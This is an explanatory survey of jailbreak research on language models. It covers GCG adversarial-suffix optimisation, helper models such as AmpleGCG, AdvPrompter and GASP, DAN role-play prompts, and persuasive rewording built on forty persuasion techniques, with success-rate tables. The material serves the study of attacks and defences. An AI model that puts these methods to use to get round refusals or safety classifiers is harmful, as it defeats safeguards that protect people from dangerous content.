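# Persuasive Rewording and Adversarial Suffixes as Jailbreaks of Language Models

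## Refusals, jailbreaks and helper models

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it would otherwise refuse to produce. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also published automatic methods. One adds a string of optimised, mostly unreadable text to the end of a request. Another uses a second language model to reword the request persuasively.

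### How a chat model produces a reply

Models read and write tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced the suffix method, treats a model as exactly this, a mapping from a sequence to a distribution over the next token:

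p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from all the text before it. To write a reply, the software picks a token from the model's probability distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. So the opening words of a reply become part of the input that determines the rest.

A conversation works the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who use open models, describes how software joins the messages in a chat into one sequence of tokens. Marker tokens show where each message starts and whether it came from the developer, the user or the assistant. The developer's standing instructions form the "system" message. The final marker usually opens the assistant's turn, and if the software leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.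 The user controls only part of the sequence, but the user's words and the developer's instructions are both tokens in it, and both affect what comes next.

### How developers train a model to refuse

Training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues a harmful request much as it would continue any other text. Developers then adjust the model, typically in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own replies, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Both stages change the model's token probabilities so that, after a harmful request, tokens that begin a refusal become likely and those that begin an answer become unlikely.

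Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in the reply that shift happens. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the safety-trained and base versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The safety-trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Base Llama gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions and base Gemma for 85.4%. When the researchers started the base models' replies with an apologetic refusal and let the models continue, the harmful share fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma, without any safety training.

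Conversely, when Qi and colleagues started the safety-trained models' replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than half. They also compared the trained and base models' probabilities for each token in harmful answers, and found that safety training had changed them mainly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

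These are small models from several years ago, so the exact figures should not be applied to current ones. But *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) gathers later findings that support the same pattern, including that the first refusing word typically appears within the first twenty tokens of a reply.

A model's refusal is a likely continuation, not the result of checking the request against a fixed rule, and its probability depends on every token in the input. This sensitivity to wording also causes over-refusal, in which models refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* illustrates the risk with a person who asks where to "shoot" a good photo, a question whose wording resembles that of a dangerous one.

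Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, call the older approach to safety training brittle, because it trained models to sort requests into safe and unsafe and so could fail when a user concealed a request's purpose. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training to judge the reply instead. Each reply gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A plainly unsafe reply therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a partial answer that stays general can still get a substantial one. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of October 2026, lists harm minimization among the five values meant to guide its models. Safe behavior is still only a trained tendency, however, so some developers add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens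 requests or replies and can block them.

### What counts as a jailbreak

The word "jailbreak" comes from mobile phones, where it meant removing the manufacturer's restrictions. In *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) date that usage to the first iPhone in 2007 and find no single event that started the jailbreaking of AI.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave a definition of a jailbreak that later work largely follows. The attacker takes a request P that the model has been trained to refuse and sends a modified request P′ instead. The attack succeeds if the reply is an on-topic answer to P. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write the modification as a function, P′ = T(P). In their version, a judge (a person, rule or model) decides whether the attack succeeded by comparing the reply with P, not P′, because T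 may have changed the text so much that P′ no longer shows what the attacker wanted.

Prompt mutation means changing the wording of a request, or adding to it, without changing what it asks for. The target model is the model under test, and a helper model is a second model that produces the altered requests.

A harmless example shows how different two mutations can be. Suppose a developer has trained a restaurant's cooking assistant to discuss any dish but never to give out the recipe for the house onion soup. A customer asks for the recipe and the assistant declines.

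An adversarial suffix is a run of extra tokens added after the customer's question, which is left unchanged. The tokens include stray punctuation, parts of words and fragments that look like computer code, and together they make no sense to a human reader. A search program chooses them by swapping tokens in and out and keeping the swaps that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Once the reply has begun that way, the recipe is the natural continuation.

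In persuasive rewording, the helper model receives the customer's plain question and the name of a persuasion technique, and writes an entirely new message in ordinary prose. The message might cite the opinion of a famous chef or describe a grandmother who used to make the soup. The request is still for the same recipe, but it now comes with a reason to grant it. Researchers call such a message a persuasive adversarial prompt, or PAP.

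Anyone could tell these two messages apart at a glance. A program can often do it too, by computing perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all n tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10; if it gave every token one in five thousand, it is 5,000. Gibberish scores high. The grandmother message scores about as low as any other fluent paragraph.

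### Access, transfer and success rates

The two mutations also require different access to the target model. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only the replies. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the 2023 search method that first produced reliable suffixes, needs gradients, while persuasive rewording does not. Xu and colleagues class rewording among the attacks that can run without any feedback from the target.

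Suffixes can work on closed models, even though optimising them this way requires access to a model's weights, because an attack developed on one model may succeed against another. This is called transfer. The 2023 suffix paper optimised its strings on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and then used them, with varying success, on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

Studies usually report how well an attack works as an attack success rate, but they use different denominators. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, divides confirmed jailbreaks by attempts. Other studies try each request several times, count it as broken if any try works, and divide by the number of requests. A mutation that works one time in five scores 20% by attempts, but about 89% by requests if each request gets ten independent tries.

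### From hand-written jailbreaks to automatic ones

The best-known early jailbreak, DAN (for "Do Anything Now"), appeared in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The prompt had the model play a character with no restrictions. Its author, an electrical engineering student who posted on Reddit as walkerspider, told Business Insider that the original took about an hour. Walkerspider meant the character to be neutral, and thought the restrictions were also blocking content that should have been allowed.

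Writing such prompts became a hobby for some people. In early 2023 Alex Albert started the website Jailbreak Chat, where visitors could submit jailbreaks and try out other people's. Fortune (2023) reported that Albert compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game. Users voted prompts up or down according to whether they worked, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used the net votes as a rough record of each prompt's success.

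For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, which averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. Most of the 803 accounts that contributed jailbreaks did so once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than a hundred days. The five most effective prompts succeeded in 95% of attempts against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

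After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, the success rates of about 71% of the prompts fell below 10%. When Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, a crude form of prompt mutation, the prompts' success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The update had apparently blocked particular wordings more than the technique behind them.

Writing prompts by hand is slow, but attempts to automate it by searching over tokens mostly failed until GCG in July 2023. In January 2024, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the persuasive method, which trains a helper model to apply forty techniques drawn from social science. Two methods from 2023 listed by Xu and colleagues, PAIR and TAP, had already used a helper model to keep rewriting a request based on another model's replies. Zeng and colleagues added the catalogue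 of human persuasion techniques and a claim about what kind of thing a language model is.

### Where researchers disagree

That claim is one source of dispute. Zeng and colleagues hold that suffix attacks treat the model as an algorithm, whereas persuasion treats it as a human-like communicator, and that safety research had neglected the second kind of risk. Qi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for suffixes and several other attacks, which is that they all get the model past the first few tokens, where it would otherwise begin a refusal. They do not set out to explain persuasion. Wei and colleagues argue that some jailbreaks set a model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe, while others use kinds of input that safety training never covered. The dispute matters in practice because if the attacks exploit a single weakness, one repair might stop them all.

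It is also unclear how far the early results still apply, because the best-known success rates come from models that developers replaced long ago. Franco tested recent Anthropic models and found that one-shot persuasion succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5 and in 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1, so success rates have not declined steadily with each new model.

Researchers disagree about the prospects for defence. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that jailbreaks may be inherent to the way developers train models, and that making models larger would not help. Xu and colleagues find that research on defence lags far behind research on attack, partly because an attacker needs only one method that works. However, developers can now combine better training with separate classifiers, and experiments will have to test whether any such combination holds against an attacker who knows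 about it.

Earlier work found that elaborate jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Opus 4.6, a much stronger model running at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. If stronger models continue to lose less, developers cannot count on a successful jailbreak producing a poor answer.

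## Optimised suffixes and the model as a text predictor

Researchers could fool image classifiers long before people began jailbreaking chatbots. They changed the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph by amounts too small for a person to see, and the classifier gave it a different label. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues argue that language models trained to refuse have adversarial examples too. If so, the weakness may be hard to repair, since developers have had little success repairing it in image classifiers.

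### The case from image classifiers

Zou and colleagues point out that almost nobody uses the best defences for image classifiers. These defences need a lot of computation, make the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, and usually protect against only a narrowly defined kind of attack. Programs meant to detect altered pictures also failed, because an attacker could fool the detector and the classifier together. Adversarial training has the best record. Developers attack the model while training it and teach it the correct response each time, but this also tends to reduce accuracy.

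The argument carries over to language models fairly directly. Refusal training makes harmful answers unlikely for the inputs it covers, which are mostly requests in ordinary language and the tricks that human testers think of. The trained model can still write the harmful text, and there are vastly more possible inputs than any training could cover, so it would be surprising if the refusal held for all of them. A search program can find an exception without an explanation of why it works, and if developers train the model to refuse that input, the search can start again. Zou and colleagues cite a similar conjecture by Yotam Wolf and colleagues that any training that weakens an unwanted tendency without removing it leaves the model open to adversarial prompts. Zou and colleagues suggest that researchers look for alternatives to repairing a model that can already produce harmful content.

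Automatic searches had mostly failed against language models before 2023, but GCG succeeded by making small changes to existing methods. The earlier failures therefore showed that the searches were weak, and were little evidence that language models were sturdier than image classifiers. Anyone who now calls a model robust because the known attacks fail on it may only be seeing that those attacks are weak.

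Language models are harder to defend than image classifiers in one respect. Someone attacking an image classifier has to keep the changes small, because a picture altered enough to show something else should get a new label. Someone attacking a language model can add any text to a harmful request, because no addition should make a harmful answer acceptable. However, suffixes that are gibberish are easy to spot.

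The argument so far rests on precedent, and Zou and colleagues leave open whether adversarial training might work better on language models. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studied a harmless version of the problem, in which the forbidden output was the word "purple". After fine-tuning and adversarial training, it was still possible to find suffixes, but the search took longer and sometimes needed a hand-written starting point. This supports the claim that such repairs are incomplete, though they may still be useful to a developer who is content to make an attack slow and expensive.

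### What the search minimises

A search program needs a score to compare suffixes. Zou and colleagues score a suffix by how likely it makes an affirmative opening, in which the model agrees to the request and repeats it. For the restaurant assistant that keeps its onion soup recipe secret, the opening would be "Sure, here is the recipe for the house onion soup". The program could instead use the probability that the model writes one particular harmful answer, but there are many ways to answer a request, and the chosen wording might be unlikely. The resulting suffix would also suit only that request.

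The target response repeats the request because a program that aimed only for the word "Sure" might settle on a suffix meaning "never mind, tell me a joke". The model would then agree to tell a joke and leave the original request unanswered.

Write x for the whole input, including the suffix, and y₁, …, y_H for the tokens of the opening. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is the negative log probability of the opening:

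L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

In an invented example, the opening has only three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.8 with the first suffix the program tries. The product is 0.008, and the loss, which is the product's negative natural logarithm, is 4.83. After some substitutions, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.95. The product rises to about 0.26 and the loss falls to 1.36, making the opening roughly thirty times as likely.

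In both cases most of the loss comes from the first token, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training acts mainly on the start of a reply.

The formula contains no term for harm or for the content of the answer. However, the affirmative opening can't fully explain why suffixes work, since *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that many suffixes still help when the researchers write the opening themselves.

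### Why the search is hard

An attacker can change an image gradually. The gradient shows which way to adjust each pixel, so the attacker adjusts them all slightly, recalculates the gradient and repeats. A suffix can't be changed gradually because it is made of tokens, and there is no token a tenth of the way from "soup" to "ladle". Trying every suffix is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives more than 10²² suffixes of just five tokens.

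One way around the difficulty is to work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Embeddings can vary smoothly, and Zou and colleagues found attacks with them fairly trivial to construct. But the resulting numbers usually match no actual token, so they can't be entered in a public chat window, which accepts only text. PEZ, an earlier method, is meant to solve this by repeatedly moving the numbers to those of real tokens, but in Zou and colleagues' tests it never got a model to produce an exact target string.

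GCG uses gradients only to shortlist token substitutions. For each position in the suffix, the gradient estimates how the loss would change if a different token were there. The estimate is rough because gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. So the program runs the model on a sample of the promising substitutions, measures the true loss for each, keeps the best and starts again. The method is called "greedy" because it always takes the best immediate improvement, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

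An older method called AutoPrompt is nearly the same as GCG, but it chooses one position in advance and compares substitutions only there, while GCG compares substitutions across all positions. With the same amount of computation, this difference raised the success rate on one of the tests below from 25% to 88%.

### What makes a suffix universal

A suffix found for one request may depend on that request's wording. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* examined more than a thousand suffixes, each optimised for a single request to Google's open model Gemma 2. Most also worked on more than 2% of the other harmful requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

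To find a suffix that works more widely, the program adds up the loss over many requests, each followed by the same suffix:

L_total = Σⱼ L(requestⱼ + suffix)

The program then chooses substitutions by their effect on the total. Suppose the restaurant assistant has twenty secret recipes. A token that helps a great deal with the onion soup but makes the other nineteen openings less likely will usually raise the total, so the program will reject it. The tokens it keeps exploit something the requests have in common. Such a suffix is called universal if it also works on requests that were not used in the search.

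Zou and colleagues summed over several models in the same way to improve transfer, since this favours suffixes that don't depend on the peculiarities of any one model.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Zou and colleagues first tested GCG on two open models with seven billion parameters each. Vicuna-7B learned to chat by imitating ChatGPT's replies, and Meta had given Llama-2-7B-Chat much more thorough safety training.

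The harder test was to make a model output an exact harmful string, using the optimised tokens as the user's entire message. Across 100 strings, GCG succeeded on 88% with Vicuna and 57% with Llama-2. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%, and two other methods succeeded on none.

In the other test, the suffix followed a harmful request, and an attack counted as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. The researchers optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2. Oddly, suffixes tailored to individual requests worked less often on Llama-2, at 56%.

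Other researchers have found Llama-2 much harder to break. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, report 39% for a universal GCG suffix on the same model, again over 100 requests. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, report 1.0% with one attempt per request. These studies used different test requests and judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but luck in the search also seems to matter. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, optimised three suffixes on two sizes of Llama-2 together, and two of the suffixes drew no harmful replies from either model. I therefore read the 84% as what a good run can achieve.

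The results on closed models attracted the most attention. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models, then sent them with 388 harmful requests to commercial systems. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful reply.

| Target model | Request alone | With one suffix | If any of several suffixes worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
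| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker could try four suffixes, three short ones and a longer one made by joining them. The PaLM 2 figures favour the attacker even more, because the researchers checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any complied. The 2.1% for Claude 2 is about eight requests out of 388. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in front of the chat version of Claude explained some of its resistance.

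In the paper that introduced adversarial suffixes, one author also took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5 and reworded them by hand, spending no more than thirty seconds on each. Nearly all of them then worked, so some of the success depended on how a person phrased the request.

These figures are historical. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes developed on a small Qwen model and planted in material for an AI agent to read. Their success rates were below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

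### Did the suffixes transfer only because Vicuna imitated ChatGPT?

Vicuna was trained on data from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. Vicuna was therefore a partial copy of GPT-3.5, so it is unsurprising that a suffix optimised on Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5. On this view, the 86.6% is weak evidence of how well suffixes transfer between unrelated models, and the 2.1% for Claude 2 may be a better estimate.

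Zou and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Research on image classifiers had already established that attacks transfer much better between a model and its imitation than between independent models. They proposed building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 to test whether transfer to those models improved. One of their results offers some support for this idea. Suffixes optimised on LLaMA models that had been trained on Claude's outputs transferred best, on average, to a set of closed models. But that average covers several targets, so we can't tell from it whether the gain came from Claude.

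In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) came closer to the proposed test. They measured how similar 20 open models are and ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts of many kinds, not only suffixes, on each. They counted two models as similar if harmless prompts with similar internal representations in one model tended to have similar representations in the other. When two models were very similar, a prompt that worked strongly on one was consistently likely to work on the other. Results varied among dissimilar models, and some pairs still shared many weaknesses.

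They then deliberately made models more alike by training one to imitate another's replies to harmless requests. The training included none of the imitated model's harmful replies. Jailbreaks developed on the imitator afterwards transferred better to the model it had imitated. So the objection is right that imitation increases transfer, and imitation probably explains a good part of the GPT-3.5 result. This gives developers of closed models little reassurance, because anyone who can use a model can collect its harmless replies.

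Imitation may not fully explain why the suffixes transfer. Claude 1 and PaLM 2 had no such connection to Vicuna, yet a single suffix worked on more than a third of requests to each, though the attack had eight chances per prompt on PaLM 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text may end up with similar weaknesses.

Meade and colleagues provide the best evidence against that suggestion. They optimised suffixes on the same groups of models as Zou and colleagues and tested them on 13 open models, measuring how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies compared with the plain request. The average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling. Suffixes optimised on either the smaller or the larger Llama-2 model didn't even transfer reliably to the other. Meade and colleagues did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer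 to GPT-4.

They attribute the pattern to how each model learned to refuse. Models that had only been trained to imitate example replies, such as Vicuna, broke easily, even when they refused plain requests well. The resistant models had also been through preference optimisation, in which training favours the replies that human or automatic raters prefer. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it had been through preference training too and the suffixes still worked on it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, which would explain fairly well why suffixes optimised on Vicuna also work on GPT-3.5.

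I think the view of Zou and colleagues holds up fairly well as a claim that such suffixes exist, but poorly as a claim that they transfer between models. Vicuna's training has no bearing on whether a suffix optimised on Llama-2 can break Llama-2, and the comparison with image classifiers rests on results of this kind. The danger to closed models depends on transfer, which has turned out to be inconsistent and strongest between related models.

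### Helper models that write suffixes

Paulus and colleagues found that GCG takes about twenty minutes to produce a suffix tailored to one request and more than five hours to produce a universal one. In 2024 several groups trained helper models that can write suffixes directly in seconds.

The first of these, AmpleGCG, began with Liao and Sun's observation that the suffix with the lowest loss often failed, while many that GCG had tried and discarded would have worked. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose suffix A gives the three opening tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.99 and 0.99, and suffix B gives them 0.6, 0.55 and 0.55. GCG selects A because its loss is lower, 1.63 against 1.71. But the model then begins with "Sure" only one time in five, and otherwise it may well refuse. With B, each token of the opening is the most likely one at its position. The failures Liao and Sun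 examined resembled A, with a low overall loss that came mostly from the first token.

They therefore kept every candidate from the search and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. On 30 test requests, this raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20% to about 77%. Each broken request had more than 12,000 working suffixes on average, so blocking them one at a time would be pointless.

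Other evidence also suggests that pushing the loss lower can be counterproductive. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, transfer to closed models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, although the loss kept falling slightly. *AnchorRep* (2026) compared 15 suffixes from five models and found that those with a high loss worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, against 46.3% for those with a low loss. The sample is small, but the suggested explanation, that a long search fits the suffix too closely to the request it started from, is plausible. This might also explain why a universal suffix beat tailored ones on Llama-2 in 2023.

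Liao and Sun then trained a helper model, AmpleGCG, on the successful suffixes to produce new ones for any request. With 200 suffixes per request, it succeeded on 99% of 100 requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat and nearly 100% against Vicuna-7B. A version trained on suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco models succeeded on up to 99% of 50 requests against a GPT-3.5 model from January 2024, but only 6% to 12% against GPT-4.

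The 99% on Llama-2 is less alarming than it sounds, because on average only about 11 of the 200 suffixes worked for each broken request, or between 5% and 6% of attempts. The attack depends on making hundreds of attempts, which a company that watches for repeated failures might notice.

AmpleGCG's suffixes are still gibberish, which a perplexity filter can often catch. AdvPrompter, developed largely at Meta, writes suffixes in ordinary language. For example, it might add "as part of a lecture on French cooking" to a request for the onion soup recipe. Its training rewards suffixes that make the affirmative opening likely, with extra weight on the first few tokens, and penalises suffixes to which a language model assigns low probability. Training requires the target's token probabilities but not its gradients. For closed models, Paulus and colleagues therefore trained AdvPrompter against Vicuna-13B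 and relied on transfer.

AdvPrompter jailbroke Vicuna-7B on 33.4% of test requests with one attempt each and 87.5% with ten. Its suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, against more than 91,000 for GCG's. It also did well on Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B and Pythia-12B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on only 1.0% of requests with one attempt and 7.7% with ten, but these rates rose to 12.5% and 46.1% when it started from suffixes already developed against Vicuna. It transferred to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 better than GCG did. Paulus and colleagues called their results state of the art in the 2024 paper and "highly competitive" in the version published in 2025.

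Readable suffixes can change the meaning of a request, a problem that gibberish suffixes mostly avoid. Paulus and colleagues describe a suffix that turned a request for help with bullying into one for help with recognising it. The model gave harmless advice on prevention, but the automatic judge counted this as a success because it only checked for refusal phrases. With a stricter judge, the success rate within ten attempts on Vicuna-7B fell from 87.5% to 72.8%.

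*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) also works without token probabilities. It uses a helper model that learns only from the target's replies, so it can train directly against closed models without relying on transfer. The helper proposes readable suffixes, a judge model scores the replies they produce, and a statistical procedure uses the scores so far to predict which suffix is worth trying next. The helper then learns to favour the suffixes that scored best. Basani and Zhang report that the attack succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-4o and 59% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at a total cost of five dollars.

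I would treat GASP's figures with some caution, because one of the judges Basani and Zhang used to measure its success had also guided its search, which would tend to inflate that judge's score. On Llama-3-8B, with ten attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 71% of requests according to that judge, 34% according to an independent judge, and 1% according to a check for refusal phrases. GASP clearly outperformed AdvPrompter against the Llama models on Basani and Zhang's own set of requests, but the two were about level on the public benchmark HarmBench.

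GASP's suffixes read naturally. Basani and Zhang asked 52 people, most of them students, to rate prompts from four methods without knowing which method produced each one, and 79% found GASP's the easiest to read. Such a suffix often works as a pretext, as the lecture on French cooking does for the soup. It differs from a persuasive message mainly in its origin, because a program kept it for scoring well and nobody had to assume that the model could be persuaded.

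## Persuasive rewording and the model as a listener

Zeng and colleagues assumed that a language model might respond to persuasion roughly as a person does. They collected techniques that social scientists have studied in people and tried all of them on models.

Zeng and colleagues argue that even role-play prompts such as DAN treat the model as a mere follower of instructions. They were more concerned with ordinary users who give reasons, plead or drop names. They point out that even two-year-olds try to persuade their families, so many people will try persuasion on a chatbot without thinking of it as an attack.

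### Why persuasion might work on a model

Persuasion may work on language models because most of their training text was written by people for other people. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, describe some of the patterns a model could learn from it. Titles and credentials often come before words such as "should" and "must", praise before a request that the other person grants, and claims of scarcity before "act now". When a message contains one of these cues, the model should be more likely to give the kind of reply that usually follows, which is often agreement, even if it feels no respect or gratitude.

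Later training may strengthen the effect. Human raters tend to reward polite and cooperative replies, and Meincke and colleagues suggest that this unintentionally teaches models to respond to social cues.

Developers can't simply train a model to ignore such cues, because a useful model has to take account of what users tell it. The restaurant assistant, for example, keeps its onion soup recipe secret, but a customer with an allergy has a good reason to ask what is in the soup, and the restaurant would want the assistant to answer. Another customer can invent an allergy, and the assistant has no way to check. If it disregarded everything customers said about themselves, it would refuse both of them, including the one with a real allergy. Persuasive rewording exploits this by making a bad request resemble a good one.

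If this is right, more capable models could be easier to persuade. An argument can only work on a model that can follow it, and a weak model may not connect a story about a grandmother with the request for her recipe. Zeng and colleagues tentatively suggest that as models become more capable and helpful, they understand persuasion better and so become more vulnerable to it, though only in model families that are susceptible to persuasion.

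### The forty techniques

Zeng and colleagues drew on psychology, sociology, marketing and other fields to list forty persuasion techniques, which they grouped into fifteen strategies. The information-based strategy, for example, contains logical appeal and evidence-based persuasion. The credibility-based strategy contains endorsements by experts and authorities, and testimonials from ordinary people. Other strategies rely on relationships, emotions, social norms or scarcity. The list ends with threats, deception and "social sabotage", which includes spreading rumours.

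Each technique has a definition and an example. Logical appeal, for instance, means using reasoning to influence people, not necessarily with much information. In its example, the plain request "Please quit smoking" becomes an argument that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and heart disease, that each cigarette shortens the smoker's life by 11 minutes, and that quitting reverses some of the damage. The argument ends with the same request, reworded as an appeal to make the logical choice.

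Ordinary models often refuse to reword harmful requests, so Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a helper model to write the persuasive adversarial prompts (PAPs). They found that 92.9% of the prompts applied the intended technique and fewer than 10% overlapped with other methods such as role-play. They did not release the helper model.

### Persuading GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2

Zeng and colleagues first ran a broad scan of GPT-3.5 using 42 harmful requests, three for each of fourteen categories in OpenAI's usage policies. The helper wrote twenty versions of each request with each technique, which made 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

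GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests, but some persuasive prompts succeeded in every category. Logical appeal and authority endorsement worked best, and in certain categories more than 60% of the prompts that used them succeeded. Threats worked poorly. This is consistent with the model responding like a human listener, since people often resist threats too. But it may instead be because hostile wording resembles the messages that safety training teaches models to decline.

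Requests about fraud and illegal activity were the most likely to succeed, and requests for hateful or violent content were among the less likely. Zeng and colleagues think this is because existing guidelines define hateful content more clearly. It may also be easier to think of a respectable reason for wanting to know how a fraud works than for wanting a hateful post. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tested persuasion on open models in English and several Indian languages, found a similar pattern, with technical and procedural topics more vulnerable than hate speech.

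The best technique also depended on the request. Logical appeal was very effective for requests that amounted to practising law without a licence but less so for political campaigning. Negative emotional appeals showed the reverse pattern. Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers can't solve the problem by blocking a few techniques.

In the second experiment, they retrained the helper on prompts that had worked in the scan and gave it 50 new requests. For each request, it tried one technique after another, each in a fresh conversation, until the judge reported a success. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded within three trials. A PAP trial is one run through all forty techniques, while PAIR, which also uses a helper model, got three rounds of interaction with the target.

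| Attack | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

With ten trials, PAP succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama-2, 94% to GPT-3.5 and 92% to GPT-4.

These results show that persuasive prompts could jailbreak three widely used models, but they are weaker evidence that persuasion beats optimisation. Published figures for GCG on Llama-2 range from 1% to 84% depending on the search and the test, and the 16% here is only one of them. GCG's 0% on GPT-4 may reflect timing, because Zeng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added protections after the suffix paper came out, whereas nobody had yet had a chance to respond to PAP. Zeng and colleagues told Meta and OpenAI about their findings and warned that the prompts might stop working.

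### Changing one cue at a time

A persuasive rewording is usually longer than the plain request, has a different tone and supplies a purpose, so it's hard to tell how much the persuasion technique itself contributed to a jailbreak's success. Zeng and colleagues also didn't test whether their prompts would persuade people, although they say it would be interesting to find out.

Meincke and colleagues dealt with the first problem by comparing pairs of nearly identical messages. The team, largely from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, includes the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose seven principles of persuasion they tested. In July 2025 they reported on 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In half of these, the user asked the model to call them a jerk, which it often refused to do. The table shows how the two versions of the message differed and how often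 the model complied. Each percentage comes from 1,000 conversations.

| Principle | What the persuasive version changed | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A world-famous AI developer, not someone ignorant of AI, said the model would help | 31.9% | 72.4% |
| Commitment | The user first got the model to call them a bozo | 18.8% | 100.0% |
| Liking | The user praised the model, not humans | 28.3% | 49.6% |
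| Reciprocity | The user claimed to have spent all their time, not a little, helping the model | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Scarcity | The model had 60 seconds to help, not unlimited time | 13.2% | 85.1% |
| Social proof | 92% of other models had complied, not 8% | 90.4% | 95.8% |
| Unity | The user said the model felt like family | 2.1% | 46.5% |

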